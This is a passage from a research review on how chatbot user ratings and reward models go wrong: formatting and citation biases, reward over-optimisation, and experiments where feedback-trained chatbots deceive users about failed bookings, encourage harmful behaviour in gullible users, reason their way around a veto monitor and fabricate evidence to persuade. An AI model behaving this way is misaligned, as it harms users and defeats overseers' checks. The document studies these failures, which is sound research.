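Formatting and length are among the strongest predictors of which answer wins a vote. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then measured how well those judgements matched the votes. Their measure multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs that differ in the trait, and it runs from −1 to 1. In votes from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, ahead of factual correctness at 0.11. Correctness may have scored lower because paired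 answers differ in it less often than in formatting, or because the AI judge missed factual errors, so the scores don't prove that voters care more about formatting than about facts.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to find traits that distinguish answers, rather than starting from a list. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small network to describe the difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then named each feature. In Chatbot Arena, an answer with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than one without, after allowing for length. Across seven datasets, predictions based on these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. A few dozen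 phrases may therefore describe much of what a reward model learns from such data.

It is harder to tell which part of the formatting matters, because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. After controlling for which chatbot wrote each answer, they found that the odds of winning rose by 27% with a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text. The rise fell to 19% when they also controlled for other formatting, and to 11% when they added length and language, using a slightly smaller set of votes. An 11% rise in the odds would turn an even contest into one that the answer with more bold text wins 53% of the time.

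A more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, more than any of the formatting features. Length raised them by 8% overall, but a typical difference in length raised them by 45% when answers were short and only 6% when they were already long.

The link with bold text was much weaker in longer conversations. Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds when people voted after a single exchange, and 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen how each chatbot handles corrections and follow-up questions. The comparison can't establish this, because users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different needs.

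It is also unclear whether preferring formatted answers is a mistake. Clear headings can make an answer more useful, and better chatbots may format more. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by adjusting the site's ranking of chatbots for formatting and comparing the adjusted ranking with seven benchmarks of ability. If formatting were just a distraction, the adjusted ranking should have matched the benchmarks better than the original. It matched all seven slightly less well, although none of the differences was statistically clear.

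Bold text may win votes only because better answers contain more of it. That would only partly reassure someone training on predicted votes, because a chatbot could still increase its reward by adding bold text to the answers it already gives, as it could with bulleted lists.

A clearer case is that users tend to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations are irrelevant. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. Answers with more citations did better. In about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI system to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. A typical increase in either raised the odds of winning by about a third. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

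Users thus favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with citations that supported them. This fits the earlier point about what users can check, since they see the links at once but have to open several pages to check them. The result is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. Still, training a model to predict these votes would do little to teach it to distinguish citations that support an answer from those that don't.

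Questions and expressions of doubt do badly in several kinds of feedback. Findeis and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters slightly disfavoured answers that admitted uncertainty or ended with a follow-up question. Movva and colleagues found that paid annotators in the HH-RLHF dataset also marked down uncertain or evasive answers, by 14 points, and favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points. Together with the loss of follow-up questions on Meta AI and the delayed thumbs-up on its characters, this suggests that the bias isn't limited to one product or feedback button. In each case, people judge a single response before a question has had time to help.

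Other preferences depend heavily on the setting. Jokes and an informal tone helped an answer in Chatbot Arena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. Length predicted votes on all three voting sites but had a correlation of only 0.10 with the score from Meta's heart model. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of biases from one source of feedback covers another.

In the Community Alignment dataset, annotators compared answers written to reflect different values. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The annotators were right to mark down irrelevant mentions, but a reward model could learn to penalise the subject even in answers where it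 matters.

Once a developer has found an unwanted preference, correcting some of the labels can help. The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, often because voters chose an answer that complied with a harmful request. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 examples where the refusal feature was strongest, and the score rose to 46.2% with no clear loss in other abilities. Their algorithm found the feature automatically, but the researchers still had to decide which of the voters' preferences were mistaken.

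## What happens when ratings are pursued harder

Reversing votes against refusals helped because the voters' preferences were the problem. A reward model that predicted those votes perfectly would still have scored harmful answers higher than refusals. Other errors shrink as the reward model's predictions improve, so a developer needs to know whether an error comes from the votes or from the predictions.

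### From benefit to prediction

A user's approval of a response is a proxy for how much the response benefits them. The log, which records some of that approval, is a proxy for the approval itself, and a user-signal model's prediction of what the log would contain is a proxy for the log.

| Gap | Why the two differ | Do more ratings close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and approval | Users can't check every fact or foresee the outcome | No |
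| Approval and record | Most users stay silent, and some rate to steer the model | No |
| Record and prediction | The user-signal model has seen too few ratings | Yes, for responses like the rated ones |

On a common scale, the gaps add up:

prediction − benefit = (approval − benefit) + (record − approval) + (prediction − record).

Suppose a flattering but wrong answer helps 20% of the people who receive it, but 70% like it. Pleased users rate more often, so 85% of the recorded ratings are positive, and the reward model predicts 90%. The reward is then 70 points too high. Unlimited ratings would correct only the 5-point prediction error, leaving the reward 65 points too high.

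Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Their covariance theorem shows that sycophancy can grow even when the reward model has unlimited training data, so they attribute the problem to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling them.

Even the last gap closes only for the kinds of responses that users have rated. Training moves the chatbot towards responses that the old version rarely wrote, so few of them have ratings and the predictions are least reliable for them.

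### How true reward rises and falls

The classic measurements of over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), concern this last gap. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

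The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d).

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors offset it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

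With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where a − 2bd = 0, and returns to zero at d = a/b = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be used to find n, the number of responses needed to reach each point.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
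| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

In best-of-n sampling, choosing from four responses already achieves more than half of the best possible gain, and sampling 200 billion is impractical. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the result of the last one and the model's KL divergence from the original keeps growing. It also needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

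Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the reward is the truth plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then the share of any reward gain that is real is

variance of truth / (variance of truth + variance of noise).

If true reward and the error in measuring it have equal variances, half of the gain in measured reward is real, and true reward never falls. For it to fall, the errors have to get worse as the model moves away from familiar responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better continues to reward length after the answers have become too long.

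Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its decline. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times didn't help at all.

This experiment defines the gold score as the truth, so it has no gap between benefit and approval, or between approval and the record. The researchers acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people want. A user-signal model can suffer from both this mismatch and the over-optimisation that the experiment measures.

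### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives one, in which the highest true reward that training can reach grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. The KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with log M, so ten times as much data raises that limit by only about 2.3.

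The researchers derived the rule mathematically and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted closely, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, though, a plain log M fitted almost as well. The researchers have not yet tested the rule on human preferences. If it also holds for user ratings, a company with a huge collection of ratings has less of an advantage than the size of the collection suggests, even on the one gap that data can close.

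Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. KTO also trains directly on labels, so it probably has the same problem.

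Collecting fresh labels is more promising. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training on a small language model. In each round, a gold model labelled the latest responses and the researchers trained a new reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains mostly tailed off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four in every training setup they tried. Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked best. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable than continuing from the latest one, which often failed to recover if it had over-optimised early. Chatbot makers can collect fresh ratings with every release, which is an advantage over a fixed set of paid comparisons. Those ratings update the reward model's predictions of what users prefer, but they don't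 change the preferences themselves.

A more accurate reward model can be worse to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two stories is better. Its gold model had learned from Reddit votes, which, like user ratings, come from whoever chooses to click. One judge with 4 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and training raised its agreement with the gold model from 60% to 83%. A story-writing model that then learned from this judge rose to a gold rating of 803 before falling to 501. Another, which learned from the judge as it was before that training, finished at 542.

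Judges that answered without reasoning agreed with the gold model less often, but produced better writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A limited check with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The result still fits the earlier observation about Meta's heart model, that predicting well on ordinary responses doesn't make a model a safe training target.

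### What a KL penalty can do

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model to responses for which its reward is trustworthy, but the penalty doesn't change which responses score highest. In the earlier flattery example, training at β = 10 raised the share of flattering responses from 50% to 88%. With a penalty ten times as heavy (β = 1), the share still rises to 55%, and no penalty, however heavy, would make it fall below 50%.

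The protection also weakens if the developer moves the starting point between rounds, because the effects add up. A company that starts each release from the last one may see only small changes each time but a large change over a year.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. In their reinforcement learning runs, true reward depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty only made the model settle sooner. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In small simulated environments, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee. The rule prevented the decline in true reward every time, but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

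The penalty can still be useful. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model on a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. Training without a penalty lowered the score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.8.

Limiting KL divergence has a weakness, however. The divergence is an average, so rare behaviour contributes little to it. If the starting model gives a bizarre response once in a billion times, raising that to 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of only about 0.15, a quarter of that produced by choosing the best of four responses. If the reward model mistakenly scores the bizarre response 1,000 points too high, the average reward rises by 10.

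An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model. It also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

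The researchers looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found no clear sign of them. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the reward by only 0.03, too little to justify the divergence.

The heavy-tail result is probably not the main worry for user ratings, because a predicted chance of a thumbs-up lies between 0 and 1, so no response can score 1,000 points too high. A developer who uses the log-odds instead loses that protection. But limiting the reward doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the toy example with responses A, B and C, the rewards were between 0 and 1, and quality still collapsed.

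Ratings clearly fail the condition that errors be independent of quality. Errors are larger for flattering answers and for answers nobody can check, and those answers differ in quality from the rest. Even errors that average out to zero can do harm. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward is exactly right for very good and very bad responses and noisy for middling ones, with no bias at any level of quality. Under extreme optimisation, the highest-scoring responses are all middling ones that the noise has overrated, and average quality is the same as before optimisation.

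Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring distance with the chi-squared divergence instead, which penalizes rare responses much more heavily. For the bizarre response above, it is about 100,000, compared with 0.15 for the KL divergence. In their language model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.9 and the KL penalty 16.8, a difference too small to settle which is better. Both penalties limit how far training moves the model but don't change the reward it is trained on.

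### Features the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person values several attributes but the reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another. The paper proves that if optimisation converges, it pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum.

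Their example is a feed of recommended content with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Optimising only revenue and engagement first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. The total then falls to 14 as revenue and engagement approach 7.1 and the others approach zero. It rises and then falls because the reward omits two things that people value, not because of errors in a reward model.

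A stronger theorem states that value eventually falls below any given level. It assumes that an omitted attribute can get bad enough, that pushing the world far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that optimisation of a fixed reward continues to the limit.

User ratings only partly fit the theorem's assumptions. They do omit some things, such as errors that users can't detect and harm that comes later. Some of what they omit conflicts with approval, since a reply can't fully support a user in a quarrel and also explain that the user was wrong. But a correct answer can also be friendly. The theorem also assumes that more of every attribute is always better, whereas users don't want unlimited warmth. And developers stop training long before reaching any limit. The theorem is therefore good evidence for how harm arises, but it is a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

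As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding steady the attributes that the reward omits or regularly updating the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. Chatbot makers can update the reward between releases if someone notices what the ratings have missed.

Small mistakes in a reward can matter more over long conversations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for an intermediate step towards a goal. In its example, the step earns a twentieth as much as the goal. Reaching the goal sends the system back to a long unrewarded stretch, so it earns more by staying at the intermediate step forever. A chatbot could face a similar choice if it earned a little for every pleasant turn and a lot for solving the problem, after which the user leaves. The argument applies only when training adds up rewards over a whole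 conversation, so scoring each response separately avoids the problem.

### When a reward can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call an imperfect reward hackable if switching from one possible model to another can raise its average while lowering the true reward. They prove that if every mixture of behaviours is possible, the only unhackable rewards are those that give all models the same score and those that rank all models exactly as the true reward does.

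A reward can fail this test even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose three responses have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. One model always gives the middle response. Another gives the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The second model has the higher average true value, at 0.55 against 0.5, but the first has the higher average reward, at 0.6 against 0.55. Under the definition that Wang and colleagues use, this reward isn't misspecified, because it ranks the responses correctly.

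Language models choose responses by probability, so they can produce such mixtures. The theorem also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which holds for a chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. Training a chatbot on user ratings therefore meets the theorem's conditions, so the reward is almost certainly hackable.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the exponential formula would never switch from the mixture to the middle response in the example. Higher rewards always go with higher true values there, so each increase in β moves probability towards better responses and true reward only rises. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

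When there are only a few models to choose from, and they behave differently, some imperfect but unhackable reward always exists. Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms, and can only clean each room or leave it. A reward that counts just two of the rooms is safe. A reward that counts just one fails, because it gives a higher score for cleaning that room than for cleaning both of the others. Using ratings to choose between a few finished versions of a chatbot is therefore less risky in principle than training on them, although the theorem doesn't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a safe reward.

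### Wrong from the start, or pushed too far

Some rewards do harm from the first step of training, while others help at first and risk doing harm only if training goes too far. People often call both "over-optimisation". By the covariance theorem, a little training helps if benefit and reward tend to be high together in the starting model's ordinary responses, and hurts if benefit tends to be low where reward is high. Laidlaw and colleagues make this distinction by counting a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the starting model's behaviour, which excludes a reward that is the opposite of what people want. They call it reward hacking when optimising a proxy leaves the true reward below its starting level.

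User ratings can favor good answers on some prompts and bad answers on others. Suppose 80% of prompts are questions whose answers users can check, and a correct answer raises the probability of a thumbs-up by 0.3. The other 20% come from people who were at fault in a quarrel, and telling them so lowers that probability by 0.2. The model starts out giving good answers half the time on both kinds of prompt.

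| β | Good answers to checkable questions | Good answers about quarrels | Good answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 57% | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 12% | 79% |

A developer who watches only the overall figure sees steady improvement and no peak at which to stop, while advice about quarrels gets worse throughout. Lowering β slows the damage but gives up most of the benefit elsewhere, and more ratings wouldn't help. The developer needs a different reward for prompts about quarrels, or has to leave them out of the ratings training. But the usual remedies for over-optimisation are right for checkable questions: fresh ratings, a better user-signal model and a limit on how far training goes.

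It can be hard to tell whether a reward conflicted with helpfulness from the start or was pushed too far. Lambert notes that too much preference training can leave a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even when no measurement shows reward hacking. Testing several strengths of optimisation helps, because a reward that is sound at first should produce a gain at the weakest setting. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the helpfulness score was already slightly lower at the smaller of the two weights, which suggests that the reward conflicted with helpfulness from the start.

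## When the model learns to influence or avoid the rating

A model can add flattery, bold text and warm farewells to almost any response. Training can also teach it a strategy, meaning behaviour that depends on the situation, such as claiming success when a task has failed. Strategies can raise ratings because the reward comes from a person, and the chatbot's messages affect what that person believes, feels and sees before clicking. The exponential formula favours whatever earns a high reward, so a lie that leaves the user content becomes more likely in the same way as a correct answer does, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

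### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for getting good feedback by harmful means, and they tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings produces it. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations with users played by a language model, which also rated the responses from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the lowest-rated sixteenth, then trained the chatbot on those labels with KTO. They repeated this with the updated chatbot until the ratings levelled off.

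They chose four kinds of use in which they expected problems:

- In therapy talk, users describe a temptation, such as drinking, theft or violence, and give high ratings to responses that support it.
- In booking assistance, the chatbot calls a booking tool that always fails, and users can't see the error message.
- In action advice, users ask whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings of later messages.
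- In political questions, users hint at their views and ask for the chatbot's opinion.

| Setting | Average rating before | Average rating after | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.3 | 8.6 | To encourage the harmful behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | 2.9 | 8.3 | To claim that the booking had worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
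| Action advice | 8.4 | 9.5 | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | 6.8 | 9.6 | To agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

In booking assistance, the chatbot raised its ratings by changing what users believed. In action advice, it did so by influencing their actions, which affected how they felt when they rated the next message. When one user with a transplanted organ asked about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medicine, the trained chatbot replied that one missed dose wouldn't make much difference.

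The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, which surprised the researchers because KTO can learn only from responses the model already gives. The rounds probably build on each other. The most supportive responses in one round get a thumbs-up, so the next round's responses are more supportive on average, and the most supportive of those get a thumbs-up. The researchers also saw harmful behaviour increase in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

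### Harm aimed at a few users

In these experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people with a drinking problem would appreciate a chatbot that helped them resist drinking. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded support for harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read short notes about each user that described the gameable users as easily led and the others as independent.

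The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. In one comparison, a restaurant owner wrote that he had been shouting at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The chatbot suggested looking for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more often when they described him as suggestible.

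This training raised the average rating given by gameable users from 4.3 to 6.5, and the average given by other users from 6.8 to 7.1. A company that looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement in both groups.

The majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority, because the covariance theorem applies to each prompt separately and the notes are part of the prompt. Suppose that supporting a harmful wish raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.4 among 2% of users and lowers it by 0.4 among everyone else, and that the starting model supports such wishes 1% of the time. At β = 10, the ideal solution supports them 36% of the time with the 2% and 0.02% of the time with everyone else. The overall rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, so the model would appear to have become safer when averaged over all users.

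The chatbot could also target gameable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In further experiments, half of the users were gameable, and their notes differed from the others' only in mentioning a preference for red over blue. The chatbot learned to target them even faster. Without notes, and with only subtle differences between users' opening messages, it struggled to tell the groups apart until it had seen a second message. When the opening messages were identical, it still learned to use the user's reply as a cue. In these harder versions, about 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful. Because the cues were weak, so were about 20% of conversations with the other users, who would have rated the harmful advice badly.

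In a summary of their work, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share, since a language model can learn about Paris even if little of its training data is about Paris. If so, a product with hundreds of millions of users could supply enough examples even if very few of them are gameable. The experiments didn't test this separately.

### Reasoning that supports the reward

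The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its goals and motives in a scratchpad before it replied. They had trained it without a scratchpad, on therapy conversations in which 10% of the users were gameable.

The reasoning changed along with the advice. One user was thinking of taking methamphetamine to stay awake at work. The chatbot reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job when its notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but reasoned about the dangers of a relapse when they described him as willing to examine his addiction. In both cases, it described its advice in the scratchpad as good for him. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot usually still recommended it, in one case arguing that the doctors were wrong. It reasoned its way to advising against the drug in only one of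 20 attempts.

Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". Openly exploitative reasoning was rare, so a monitor checking only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the problem. The training put no direct pressure on the scratchpad, so this is a stronger case of spillover than Google's run with hidden reasoning, in which hack-related wording barely changed. However, the researchers mostly read individual examples, and they prompted the model very forcefully to explain its motives. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

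### Why standard tests missed the problem

The researchers ran three public tests on the trained models. The first measures how much a user's suggested answer changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures whether the model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it. The third measures how often the model completes sentences in a toxic way. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

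| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The model that encouraged a few users' addictions did slightly better than the original on all three tests, and the model that lied about bookings scored the same as before. The tests contain no notes about gullible users and no failed bookings, so they never create the situations where the harmful strategies appear. The researchers recommend inspecting outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

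### Two safeguards that backfired

As a safeguard, the researchers mixed the user ratings with two public datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the test scores to 0.06 and 0.24 for the two kinds of sycophancy and 0.04 for toxicity, all better than before any training. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

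The other safeguard was a veto. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried having it judge harm with a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale. In another version, they used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. The veto often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two ways.

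In therapy talk and political questions, the veto model flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Among the conversations that passed, mildly supportive responses got better ratings than neutral ones. Training pushed the chatbot towards more support, even past the point where the veto applied. In therapy talk, the veto model eventually rejected almost everything the chatbot wrote. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing harmful examples may not be enough if users consistently prefer the harmless examples that are slightly closer to being harmful.

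In booking assistance, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. When one user wanted a film festival pass and the tool failed, the chatbot remarked that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. The veto model often let such responses through, even though it had access to the error message and instructions to look for hidden errors. Users discover a false booking when they arrive at the venue, but they may never discover the problem if they decide to stay at home.

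### How much simulated users can show

The most serious objection to these experiments is that no real person gave a rating. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and in the action-advice experiment, the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues accept that the settings are partly unrealistic, but argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to rate this way. They think such users probably exist, because people enjoy validation, rate before the consequences arrive, can't see everything a chatbot does and sometimes want harmful answers. They add that repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and might be unethical.

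This is a good reply to the claim that most users are more sensible than the simulated ones. Claude's users also gave an above-average share of thumbs-up to conversations that had left them with false beliefs, which suggests that gameable feedback exists. But the reply doesn't address how rare and noisy real ratings are. The researchers labelled an eighth of all conversations, chosen by precise scores, whereas Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns and clicked for many different reasons. A company can make up for rare ratings by collecting more conversations, but it would also use other rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, that discourage gaming. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from gameable ratings, but not how often this happens in a real product.

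### Evaluators who approved of wrong answers

Williams and colleagues cited a supporting experiment with real people, published at about the same time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

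The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgements by evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
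| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, when the question-answering model defended a wrong answer, it invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluators' tests caught only the original program's error.

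It is now doubtful that this work shows standard training teaches models to mislead people, though researchers often cited it as evidence of that. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens, although passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The question-answering model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could favour only arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

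The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at around 50%. With the same setup but incomplete passages, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn, but perhaps not all of the original result. The critics didn't rerun the human study or the experiment with the other reward model, and they only briefly examined the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

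Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything. The design reasonably models a chatbot user who rates an answer without reading the source, but it poorly models a chatbot that could have read the source and answered correctly. The human results still show that training can make wrong outputs more convincing when the reward ignores correctness, but they don't show that standard training on annotators' judgements usually does so. Carroll was also a joint first author of the simulated-user experiments, and the critics accept that optimising for user feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

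### Later evidence on persuasion

Other experiments support the same conclusion and don't depend on the disputed code. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on approval raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the shoppers were real people, and they did worse with the chatbot trained on immediate judgements.

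Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models directly for changing someone's mind. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims. With a sceptical juror, training raised the average shift in belief for the smaller of the two main models from 0.49 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

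Several honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward didn't depend on whether the persuasion was honest. The models also became worse at recognising claims they had made up, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial, so some of the false claims may have been errors rather than lies. Training a model to detect fabrication didn't reliably make it more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few clean demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct. The juror was a language model that gave a probability of guilt rather than a user rating, so the experiment is evidence about rewarding influence in general.

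### A coding model trained on its users

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published one of the few accounts of such strategies in a live product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes training the company's coding model, Composer, on how users respond to the model's work. Most of this feedback comes from users' behaviour, such as whether they keep an edit or complain in their next message, rather than from rating buttons.

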